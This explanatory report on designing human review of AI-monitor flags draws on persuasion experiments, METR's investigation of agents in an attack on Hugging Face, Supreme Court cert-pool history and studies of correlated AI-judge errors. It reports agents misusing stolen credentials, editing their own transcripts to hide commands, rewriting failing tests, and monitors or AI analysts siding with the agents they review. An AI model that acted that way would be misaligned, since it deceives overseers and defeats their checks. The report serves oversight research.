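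They recruited 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each analyst worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative that had subsidized an advisory service for farms. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% to justify the service, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

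The task required five decisions, and a competent analyst could defend either option in each. Turner (2026) reproduces the researchers' list of these decisions in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
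| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, without the participant's knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The comparison group for each decision was the participants whose agent favored the opposite option.

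On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, its preference determined about 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, participants chose what they would have chosen anyway and matched the agent half the time by chance, which adds the remaining 14 points.

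The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation, the decision that mattered most. The difference there was 17 points and not statistically significant. But the agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. The coin flips for those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result makes sense because the choice of measure and of farms affects the estimate, which in turn affects the recommendation.

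Few participants seem to have noticed the influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably make people less likely to follow the agent.

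The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar result from an experiment without AI. Researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as strongly as the students', but the students admitted this and the estate agents largely denied it. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to report how much its summaries influence them.

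The 86% is unlikely to apply directly to incident review. The experiment used one task with artificial data, the participants were new to farming questions, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Most importantly, both options in the experiment were always defensible. Some questions in incident review have factual answers, such as whether an agent copied a password, and a reviewer who can see the command will probably not believe a summary that denies it. Other questions, such as whether deleting a test was cheating or tidying up, are much closer to the choices in the experiment.

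An ordinary monitor may have consistent preferences even though it has no secret instruction to argue for one side. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a company uses one model to summarize every flag, a preference like this would influence all its reviewers in the same direction, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

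Removing the AI would also have drawbacks. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Reviewers of long technical transcripts would probably benefit too. The aim is to keep that help while leaving the judgment to the reviewer.

### AI summaries of long transcripts

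The people investigating the Hugging Face attack had little choice but to rely on AI. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to examine the roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on their message board. The news site Semafor compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels, which would average seven or eight novels per transcript.

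METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the team had to delegate much of its analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents." Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation." He pointed out that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were investigating, so the team could not count on them to see through everything those agents did.

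Semafor describes one of the errors, in which an AI analyst failed to clearly identify an attacking agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. The agent had used them as part of an attempt to fool Hugging Face. A second AI analyst reviewed the first one's work and suggested that it might have overstated the concern. This second review made the account less accurate, probably because of the tendency METR warned about, to side with the agent under review.

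Hall and Thompson also quote METR's warning that its team's impressions probably reflect the biases of its AI analysts. People cannot correct for those biases just by thinking harder about the summaries, because their impressions came from those summaries.

The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the agents' messages, and METR at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On its third visit, the team learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name. The agent was assigning work to hundreds of others and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. People reading the messages themselves could have made the same mistake, but a summary that described "phase one work" would have hidden the agent from anyone who relied on it.

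Ordinary review has the same weakness on a smaller scale. People at Anthropic read few transcripts, and those also reach them through the AI summaries that Pistillo and colleagues describe. The company has not extensively tested these summaries.

Long transcripts often require recursive summarization, in which a model summarizes the transcript in pieces and then summarizes those summaries. Each round can drop details. If a crucial detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 73% chance of surviving three. The chance is probably lower for a detail that looks harmless by itself. For example, a changed file path in hour two may matter only because of a deleted log in hour nine, so a summary of hour two alone could easily omit it.

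### Four ways to present a flag

The options differ in which errors a reviewer can catch.

| What the reviewer gets | Can the reviewer catch a false statement? | Can the reviewer catch an omission? | Does an AI verdict come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | There is no summary to be wrong | Yes, with enough time | No |
| Summary with linked evidence | Yes, by following the link | Rarely | Only if the summary includes one |
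| Summary without a recommendation | No | No | Not openly |
| Own judgment first, recommendation afterward | Depends on the material | Depends on the material | No |

Some indirect evidence supports showing reviewers raw transcripts. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science task with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts finished less but more often broke the work into parts and examined the agent's output. These results fit the idea that people need to handle the material themselves to judge it, but the study was small and participants chose how much to delegate, so it does not prove that delegation caused the errors.

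Time limits how much of a transcript a reviewer can read. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read 7,500 words in half an hour. Hall and Thompson note that the transcripts in METR's investigation often ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, so in half an hour the reviewer would read about 1% of a transcript that long. Reading the whole transcript is practical for short sessions, but for long ones only when the possible harm justifies several days' work.

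A raw transcript can also be false. The agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to edit their own transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. They worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found successful but small changes like this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. For serious cases, someone should compare the transcript with records the agent cannot alter, such as logs kept by the systems it contacted.

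Summaries with linked evidence are a compromise. Each claim in the summary links to the lines of the transcript that support it, so a reviewer can check it in seconds. Similarly, METR's public report quoted the agents' reasoning directly where it could, put paraphrases in curly brackets, and used angle brackets where METR was unsure what a passage meant. These markings let a reader distinguish the evidence from METR's interpretation. OpenAI limited the direct quotations to thirty for commercial reasons, although METR's private report had contained over 100. The case for linking evidence rests on common sense, not on a trial showing that reviewers make better decisions with links.

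Links also don't show reviewers what the summary left out, but two additions would help. Ordinary software, without AI judgment, can list every action of certain kinds, such as deleted files, changed permissions and connections to outside systems. The reviewer can also read a few passages chosen at random from the whole transcript. If these passages often contain something important that the summary lacks, the company has reason to distrust its summaries in general.

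Removing the recommendation is the easiest change, but the farming experiment suggests that it may achieve little. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had less measurable effect than its preferences about the steps leading up to it. A summary involves many such steps, because the model has to decide which events to mention, what to call them and whose explanation to repeat, and removing the recommendation leaves all of these in place. Hiding only the recommendations to close a flag doesn't help either, because reviewers would soon learn that a missing recommendation means "close".

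Asking for both sides may work better. KIberblick reports that the agent's influence came from arguing for one option and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might choose the other. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view first. A summary could likewise contain the strongest cases for and against the behavior being misconduct. This suggestion is untested, and a model with a preference might still write one case more persuasively than the other.

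The most direct evidence is on having reviewers record their own judgment first, and it is mixed. In the farming experiment, the agent usually stated its preference before the participant took a position. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. They held firm the other 40%, whereas people went against the agent only 14% of the time across all four analytical decisions. Committing early may therefore offer some protection, but people who take a side early probably also have stronger opinions, which could explain the difference.

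Another experiment shows that an AI adviser can sway people even after they have made their own judgment. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study in which 233 people rated four options, consulted an AI adviser, and rated the options again. The decisions included buying a fitness tracker and dealing with criticism at work. Some people had a neutral adviser, while others had one with a secret objective to promote a worse option. The biased advisers shifted preferences toward the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones, yet most people still called them helpful. The participants were consumers, not trained reviewers, and the biased advisers were set up to mislead them.

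The Transmitter gives another reason to let skilled reviewers look first. In a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when software marked suspicious areas for them. Six readers is a small group, but software that directs attention to some places may draw it away from others. That would hurt experts' performance the most if they would otherwise have looked in the right place.

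### Combining the options and testing the result

A company can combine these approaches. The reviewer could first read the automatic list of actions, the linked summary without a recommendation, and the random passages, then record a verdict and a level of confidence. The AI's recommendation would appear only after that, with the best argument on each side. The reviewer could change the verdict but would have to write down which piece of evidence led to the change.

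This still lets the AI help, because a good recommendation can point out something the reviewer missed. It also records whether reviewers changed their verdicts after seeing the recommendation, which a single final verdict would not show. Suppose that over three months reviewers change "concerning" to "false alarm" 30 times after seeing the recommendation, and make the opposite change twice. The recommendations may have been right in all 30 cases, but somebody other than the original reviewer should reread those transcripts in full. Written reasons that mostly repeat the recommendation's wording are another warning sign.

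The company should also check whether its summaries change decisions. Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*, describes a design it could copy. Finance researchers had AI models summarize parts of company reports, then asked Google's Gemini whether to buy, hold or sell the stock, once from the summary and once from the full text. As a control, they also had Gemini judge the same full text twice. Its answer changed about 11% of the time for one type of document and 9% for another. Without that baseline, a company that found different verdicts on 15% of its transcripts would blame its summaries for many differences that came only from inconsistency. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, so a test with people needs the same control.

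To measure the effect of the recommendation, a company can use old transcripts in which it has already established misconduct. It mixes them in with ordinary flags, labels a random half of the old transcripts "false alarm", and gives the other half no recommendation. Because the assignment is random, any large difference in how often reviewers recognize the misconduct must come from the recommendation. The company should tell reviewers about these tests in advance and should never attach deliberately false advice to a live incident.

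Suppose reviewers recognize 80% of the cases without advice. If bad advice lowers this to 60%, the company would need about 80 transcripts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. For a drop to 70%, it would need about 290 in each half. With ten of the fifty weekly reviews set aside for the test, detecting the larger drop would take 16 weeks and detecting the smaller one more than a year.

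A second version of the test should use harmless transcripts and correct recommendations, to measure how much good advice helps reviewers. If correct recommendations save much time and bad ones are rare, showing recommendations might be worthwhile for minor categories such as rewritten tests. For a possible theft of credentials, where one wrongly closed flag could do great harm, the same results would justify making reviewers decide before they see the recommendation.

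## Choosing between one shared filter and several separate ones

If a company uses one monitor to choose which transcripts people review, the reviewers don't see the ones it misses. The company could instead run several monitors and escalate a transcript if any of them flags it. Whether the extra monitors are worth running depends mostly on whether they miss the same transcripts as the first. The Supreme Court made the opposite change in 1972, when five justices replaced their separate readings of each petition with one shared reading.

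### The argument over the cert pool

Before the pool, each justice's chambers reviewed every petition separately. Petitions had passed 4,000 a year and most were weak, so as many as nine clerks would each conclude that the same petition had no chance.

The pool still saves a great deal of work. If all nine chambers separately read each of last year's 4,000 or so petitions, they would do about 36,000 readings. With seven justices in the pool and two outside it, each petition is read three times, for a total of about 12,000. A pool clerk writes roughly 140 memos a year, while four clerks in a chambers outside the pool would have to handle about 1,000 petitions each. The pool clerk can therefore spend around seven times as long on each petition, minus the time spent reviewing other clerks' memos.

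With a shared pool, one clerk's mistake reaches every justice in it. If the clerk overlooks a conflict between courts, seven chambers receive a memo that doesn't mention it. The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky told the ABA Journal that the pool had replaced nine sets of eyes with one. He added that clerks used to know what interested their own justice, and that this knowledge gets lost when they write for everyone. Stephen Smith, the former Thomas clerk, remembered a colleague whose pool memos had a reputation for carelessness. Many justices asked their own clerks to check those memos, but that remedy works only once people know whose memos to distrust.

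Kenneth Starr (2006), in *The Supreme Court and Its Shrinking Docket*, called the pool "unhealthily powerful." Starr, a former Supreme Court clerk and solicitor general, had criticized the pool in newspaper articles since 1993. He accepted that it was efficient but thought it sacrificed informed judgment. Like the former clerks who spoke of embarrassment over bad grants, he thought the pool pushed clerks toward denials, and he partly blamed their growing role for unresolved conflicts between courts. His example was the question of what investors must prove in a fraud case. Courts of appeals had disagreed on it since 1990, and the Supreme Court settled it, unanimously, only in 2005.

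The example shows a long delay, but Starr does not show that a pool memo caused it. His evidence about the pool is mainly remarks by clerks and justices. He does not try to explain why the docket shrank, though he calls the clerks "barriers to entry" to it. The figures in his essay fit poorly with the idea that the pool caused the decline. The Court decided 137 cases by signed opinion in the 1970 Term and 161 in the 1985 Term, after 13 years of the pool. The number then fell to 121 by 1990 and 85 by 2004. The pool grew during the first part of that fall, but Stras attributed much of the decline to new justices. By his count, reported in the ABA Journal, Justice White voted to grant about 216 petitions a term and his successor, Justice Ginsburg, only 63.

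### Palmer's comparison of memos and votes

Palmer (2001), in *The "Bermuda Triangle?"*, tested two of the critics' claims: that the pool largely decides which cases the Court hears, and that it makes its member justices vote together. The title comes from Starr, who called the pool a Bermuda Triangle because good petitions supposedly went in and never came out. Palmer took pool memos from Justice Lewis Powell's papers and the justices' votes from Justice William Brennan's. The table gives the memos' recommendations for cases the Court later accepted.

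| Advice in the pool memo | 1972–1974 Terms (310 cases) | 1984–1985 Terms (296 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, stated or implied | 33% | 51% |
| Deny, stated or implied | 8% | 24% |
| No recommendation | 47% | Under 1% |
| Another step, such as asking for the government's views | 13% | 25% |

In the pool's early years, clerks often listed reasons for and against a grant and left the choice to the justices. In 1981 they began consistently recommending a specific action, and in 1983 the memos gained a separate section for the recommendation. This did not make the justices defer more to the clerks. Among accepted cases whose memo took a side, the share with a memo advising denial rose from 19% to 32%. Palmer concludes that the memos served mainly as summaries and that the justices still chose for themselves.

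The evidence gives less support to the claim about voting together. Before the pool began, at least four of its five future members, enough to accept a case, voted the same way in 74% of accepted cases. The figure was 71% in the pool's first years and 64% in the mid-1980s, when the pool had six members. Only 29 of the cases accepted in the mid-1980s (10%) had at least four pool members following a recommendation to grant and every justice outside the pool voting to deny.

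These results count against a pool faction that controlled the docket. They provide much less evidence about the petitions the Court refused, because Powell destroyed his records of those cases. Palmer acknowledges that this makes it impossible to tell how often the justices accepted advice to deny.

The missing records matter because the disagreements make up a much smaller share of decisions once all the refusals are counted. In the 1984 and 1985 terms, the Court accepted 71 cases against a recommendation to deny, or 24% of the cases it took. By Stras's count, it also denied about 7,700 petitions in those terms, so the justices overrode fewer than 1% of the recommendations to deny. The remaining petitions may have deserved denial. The appellate lawyer Howard Bashman looked casually through some pool memos and concluded, according to the ABA Journal, that the vast majority of petitions fall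 far short of the Court's criteria. He is probably right, but he relied on the clerks' own descriptions, which would not show what a clerk had overlooked.

Likewise, reviewers at an AI company who often overrule a filter are clearly thinking for themselves, but no one can tell from their disagreements how many bad transcripts the filter discarded.

### Justices outside the pool

SCOTUSblog explains that the clerks of Justices Alito and Gorsuch advise them directly. A petition therefore gets two more readings that do not depend on the pool memo, each by a clerk who knows what their own justice cares about. Either justice can then add the petition to the discuss list.

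When a justice leaves the pool, another clerk reviews the petitions, but the justice may still not read them. Justice Stevens, for years the only justice outside the pool, relied on his own clerks' memos and did not look at the filings in more than 80% of cases, according to Starr.

Neither Starr nor Palmer measured whether these clerks catch what the pool misses. The 71 cases show that somebody saw merit in petitions the pool had advised against, but not who saw it first. Pool members can reject bad advice without outside help, since another clerk in each chambers marks up the memo. In 20 of 208 accepted cases from 1984 and 1985 in which the memo gave clear advice, no participating pool member voted as it recommended. A proper test would count the petitions the Court accepted after the pool had advised against them and a justice outside the pool had put them on the discuss list.

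Clerks inside and outside the pool may also overlook similar petitions. Discussing specialized areas such as tax law, Stras told the ABA Journal he tended to think that the appeals "falling through the cracks" were on subjects that interest clerks less. If the young clerks in all nine chambers find tax dull, a second and third reading of a tax petition will add little.

### How often two filters miss the same item

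Suppose two filters each miss 10% of concerning transcripts, and the company escalates a transcript if either filter passes it on. The company loses a concerning transcript only when both filters miss it. If the misses are independent, this happens to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of concerning transcripts.

If the misses are correlated, the figure is higher. Let *m* be the share that each filter misses. Score each filter 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so that each score has an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The correlation ρ between the two scores is their covariance divided by that variance. The covariance is the share that both filters miss minus *m*², the share they would both miss by chance:

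ρ = (share missed by both − *m*²) / *m*(1 − *m*)

Rearranging this gives the loss:

Share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both filters miss a concerning transcript is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 concerning transcripts, each filter misses 100, and both miss the same 55. The second filter catches 45 of the first filter's misses, compared with 90 if the misses were independent.

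A shared blind spot can produce this correlation. Suppose both filters always miss one kind of incident, which makes up 5.3% of the total, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% overall, and 5.5% of incidents get past both. Adding a third filter with the same blind spot lowers the loss only to about 5.3%, and adding more like it cannot lower the loss below 5.3%.

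The formula also helps with the Court's choice between one careful reader and several hurried ones. Suppose that a reader with enough time misses 10% of good petitions, and that two readers with half the time each miss 20%. If their misses are independent, both hurried readers will miss only 4% of good petitions, far fewer than the careful reader misses. At a correlation of 0.375 the two arrangements perform equally well, and at 0.5 the hurried readers do worse, with both missing 12%. The 20% is invented, but the example shows that neither side in the argument over the pool can be right about every set of readers.

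Separate filters also add false alarms. If each of two monitors wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless transcripts, the second adds as many as 10,000 flags to the queue, or fewer if some of their false alarms overlap. Ideally, the two monitors would wrongly flag the same harmless transcripts but miss different harmful ones.

### Correlated errors among AI judges

The closest measurements for AI come from "judges," models that grade other models' answers or label text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families three sets of 1,000 questions, most about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

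On the main set, the average correlation (ρ) between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which is 2.2 for nine judges. At this correlation, the number cannot exceed 2.6, no matter how many judges are added. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A second-stage filter that discards a flag because several models agree it is a false alarm could likewise give too much weight to their agreement.

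Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and using models from different companies didn't help much either. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

The whole panel did about as well as its best member on the main set (72.0% correct against 71.8%) and worse on another (78% against 84%). This result should not carry over directly to monitors, because the panel decided by majority vote and eight worse judges could outvote a good one. A monitor that can escalate a transcript by itself does not need the others to agree.

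*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared strong and weak judges on pairs of AI answers where the better answer was already known. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. When a leading model was paired with a smaller, weaker model whose weights are freely available, the correlation was 0.07. The last column below applies the formula to each correlation.

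| Judges | Average error correlation | Measured by | Missed by both, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a weaker open one | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues | 1.6% |
| Five weaker open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues | 2.9% |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | Kohli | 4.5% |
| Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues | 6.0% |

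Wrong answer keys may explain part of the 0.56 correlation between leading models' errors. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and two excellent judges made independent mistakes on 5% of items, their errors would appear correlated at about 0.33, because both would be marked wrong on the mislabeled items. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels hardly affected their estimate for weaker models, but those models make so many real mistakes that a few false ones matter less. Even after correcting for wrong labels, the leading models' errors would probably not be independent.

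### When the monitor resembles the agent

A monitor can share weaknesses with the agent it watches as well as with other monitors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

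When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the grading model or with the same underlying design. Similarly, if an agent classifies rewriting a test that keeps failing as acceptable cleanup, a monitor built from the same model may well classify it the same way.

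A different problem arises when a model reviews its own work within the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes the researchers presented the action for review in a new conversation. At other times, the model had just produced the action, or the researchers had made the conversation look as though it had.

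The models tended to be more lenient toward what looked like their own work. In new conversations, they rated working code above failing code in 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when they rated the code in their next turn and to 89% when they rated it in the same response. In one setting, the self-review format made a monitor five times as likely to approve code written in response to a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Letting models reason more did not reliably help.

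Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, so a company that tests its monitor on stored examples from other sources could miss the problem. A simple remedy is to give the transcript to a new session as material to review, which avoids most of the effect. Monitors that read finished transcripts presumably work this way already, but a coding agent that checks its own changes before submitting them often does not.

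A new session does not remove the weaknesses that two copies of a model share. A monitor might also be misaligned and withhold what it sees, and none of these measurements would reveal that.

### Choosing a second monitor

OpenAI combines powerful monitors with a variety of others. When it described how it monitors coding agents in March 2026, its main monitor was one of its most capable models, and readers asked whether such a model would report on itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that different monitors, including older models, check every trajectory several times. The researcher still thought it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models, partly because the misbehavior OpenAI mostly sees comes from models trying too hard to finish their task. A monitor with the same tendency would presumably try hard to find misbehavior, since that is its task.

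An older model is useful only if its different errors make up for its larger number of them. The formula extends to two filters with different miss rates:

Share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

In the data from Hossain and colleagues, leading models were wrong on about 11% of items and the weaker open ones on about 34%. Two leading models from different companies, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.42, would both be wrong on about 5.3% of items. A leading model and a weaker one would both be wrong on about 4.8%. The second pair does slightly better even though the weaker model makes three times as many errors, but the difference is too small to rely on, and a monitor that misjudges a third of harmless transcripts would fill the review queue with false alarms. Jha (2026) similarly found in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that a monitor's skill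 mattered more than whether it came from a different model family.

Majority votes also gave mixed results. On general questions, the three leading models together were correct 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges. On safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel won by 71.3% to 68.0%. Each difference comes from ten or fewer pairs of answers. A company could reasonably add an older model but limit its effect on the queue, for instance by letting it nominate only the five transcripts it rates most suspicious each week.

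Giving the second monitor different material may be more promising than giving it a different prompt. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. Two monitors that read only single actions will miss the same slowly developing problems. Ordinary software that lists deleted files and changed permissions should have different weaknesses from either kind of monitor. In the studies by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues, all the judges were given the same material, so the benefit of varying it is still a guess.

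A company can measure how correlated two monitors' misses are by running both on transcripts with known misconduct. Suppose each monitor misses 20 of 200 transcripts. If the misses were independent, they would have about two in common. If they have 11 in common, the correlation is 0.5, and the second monitor catches nine of the first one's misses instead of 18. Someone should then read the 11 in full. Some may turn out to be harmless transcripts with the wrong label, and the rest may share a feature that neither monitor detects.

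## Letting cases reach reviewers without the filter

Some bad transcripts will get past even two monitors with different weaknesses, so a company also needs ways for a case to reach its reviewers without a monitor's approval. At the Supreme Court, outsiders can signal that a petition matters, and a single justice can insist on discussing it whatever the pool memo recommends.

### Outside briefs and the Solicitor General

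The best-studied signal is the "friend of the court" brief that an outside group files while the Court is deciding whether to take a case. Caldeira and Wright (1988), in *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the Supreme Court*, looked at 1,906 paid petitions from the 1982 Term. The Court granted 36% of the petitions that had at least one such brief (54 of 148), but only 5% of the rest. Every petitioner claims the case is important. A brief shows that somebody else cares enough about the question to spend money on it, which a clerk could not easily learn from the petition.

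If this explanation is right, a brief should help even when it asks the Court to refuse the case, because it still shows that people think the outcome matters. The 1982 figures are consistent with this. The justices discussed 69% of petitions with an opposing brief and 25% of those without one. In the model from Caldeira and Wright's 1990 study, which controls for a petition's other features, an opposing brief roughly tripled the odds of discussion, one supporting brief multiplied them by about 4.4, and four or more supporting briefs multiplied them by about 27. The effect of opposing briefs on the final decision to grant a case is less certain. The 1988 estimate was statistically significant, but the 1990 estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and only about 40 petitions had an opposing brief.

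Groups may also choose petitions that the Court would have granted anyway. Caldeira and Wright surveyed organizations and found that they often file because their members demand it. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because members presumably demand briefs in the cases that matter most.

These briefs have since become common. *Want cert?* (2025), a post on an appellate law blog, cites an analysis that found that 68% of the cases argued in the 2024 Term had at least one at the petition stage. In *Why the Supreme Court agrees to hear some cases and not others*, Feldman studied more than 12,300 paid petitions from 2017 to 2024 and found that the grant rate still rises with the number of briefs, though each additional brief raises it by less.

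The Solicitor General's petitions are an even stronger signal. In the 1982 data, the federal government filed 49 of 1,771 petitions, or under 3%, but these accounted for 39 of the 141 grants, or 28%. The Solicitor General returns to the Court every term and would lose credibility by bringing weak cases. The Court still turned down 20% to 35% of the government's petitions, depending on the term. The Solicitor General also represents the government, so this route brings up questions that the government wants answered.

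### What one justice or a minority can do

The chief justice circulates the discuss list, and any justice may add cases to it, which corrects oversights by the chief justice or a clerk. By Caldeira and Wright's count, the associate justices added well over half of the cases on the list in the 1982 Term. In the 1940s, they had challenged Chief Justice Harlan Stone's choices fewer than ten times in five years. The justices clearly came to use this right, but the count does not show how often they were rejecting a clerk's advice, since a justice may also add a petition because a clerk recommended it.

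The default also changed. The Court once discussed every petition that was not on the dead list, but by 1975 it discussed only petitions that somebody had put on the discuss list. Justice Stevens called the difference symbolic, but it also means that the justices now deny a petition that everyone overlooks, when they would once have discussed it.

Any one justice can have a petition discussed, but granting it takes four votes. Suppose each of the nine justices independently has a 30% chance of seeing merit in a petition. At least one would see merit 96% of the time, at least four 27% of the time, and a majority of at least five 10% of the time. Real justices influence one another, so the true figures would differ. A lower threshold for discussion still makes sense, because a discussion takes minutes and a granted case takes months.

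Three votes are not enough for the Supreme Court to hear a case. Supreme Court Today's blog post *March 30, 2026* (2026) reports that three justices said they wanted to hear *Snope v. Brown*, which concerned the right to own AR-15 rifles. The Court held the petition over 15 times and then denied it.

Any justice can ask to relist a petition, which means holding it over so the justices can consider it again, according to Cockle Legal Briefs' *Supreme Court Distribution List*. Feldman found that the Court granted 1% of petitions it had never relisted, 36% of those it had relisted three or four times, and a smaller share of those it had relisted more often. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices had relisted 59 of the 76 cases they accepted for argument in the 2015 Term.

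These figures do not show that a second look changes minds. *104*, an October 2024 newsletter by Vladeck, lists several reasons for a relist. The justices may not have finished their discussion, or one of them may be writing a dissent. They may also have voted to grant already and be using another week to check for procedural defects, which Vladeck describes as the norm before nearly every grant outside the Long Conference. That check protects the Court from accepting a bad case but does not help a good petition that the justices were about to refuse.

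Extra time may sometimes help such a petition. Brenda Andrew, the only woman on death row in Oklahoma, argued that prosecutors had made her trial unfair by dwelling on her sexual history. The justices postponed their first discussion of her petition 11 times, asked the lower courts for the record, and then relisted it. Even an experienced observer could not tell from the delays what the justices were doing. Vladeck thought they might have looked for a fourth vote and failed to find one, in which case a dissent would follow. Instead, in 2025 the Court set aside the ruling against her in an unsigned opinion that *The Statistics* counts among the term's full decisions.

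A justice who cannot persuade enough colleagues to take a case can publish a dissent from the denial. Supreme Court Today's *April 20, 2026* (2026) describes *Veneno v. United States*, which the Court denied after 21 relists, with Justice Gorsuch dissenting, joined by Justice Thomas. SCOTUSblog's *Compassionate release, election rules, and procedural puzzles* reports that Justices Jackson and Sotomayor also dissented from the denial of a case about patterns of racial discrimination. A dissent comes too late to help the petitioner, but future litigants can learn from it that a question has support. By the end of March 2026, the justices had relisted another AR-15 petition ten times, though it is unclear whether earlier statements of support brought the question back.

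### Petitioners with and without advocates

Signals from outsiders are useful partly because they are expensive. If anyone could file a brief for free, clerks would learn very little from briefs. But people with money can more easily afford to send these signals and to hire a lawyer who knows what clerks look for.

Liu and Kastellec collected 91,360 petitions from 2003 to 2015. Lawyers who had clerked at the Court filed 5.6% of the paid petitions but 22% of those the Court granted. The Court granted 18.3% of their paid petitions, compared with 2.6% of those by other lawyers whose backgrounds the researchers could find.

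Former clerks tend to come from the most selective law schools, so the researchers matched each of them with lawyers from the same school and with similar experience. Matching narrows the gap to the figures already mentioned, roughly 16% against 6%. Personal ties do not seem to explain the remaining gap, because former clerks did almost as well when the justice they had worked for was no longer on the Court (17%) as when that justice was still there (20%).

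The matching made the lawyers more alike but did little to make their cases alike; for example, it did not account for whether the lower courts disagreed. Liu and Kastellec think that besides choosing promising cases, former clerks may write more persuasive petitions or signal by their presence that a case is serious. The researchers cannot separate these explanations, but their figures on opposing lawyers suggest that the choice of cases matters a great deal. When a petitioner's lawyer was not a former clerk, the Court granted 15% of petitions that a former clerk opposed and only 0.8% of those that another lawyer opposed. This is probably because people hire former clerks to oppose petitions when they see a serious risk that the Court will take the case.

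Feldman finds a similar pattern with specialist Supreme Court lawyers and suggests that hiring one to oppose a petition may make the Court more likely to grant it. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that opponents hire specialists when they fear a strong petition will succeed.

The largest gap is between people who pay the filing fee and people too poor to pay it. Liu and Kastellec's counts show how this gap relates to outside support.

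| 2003–2015 | Paid petitions | Fee-waived petitions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 19,350 | 72,010 |
| With a supporting outside brief | 7.8% | 0.1% |
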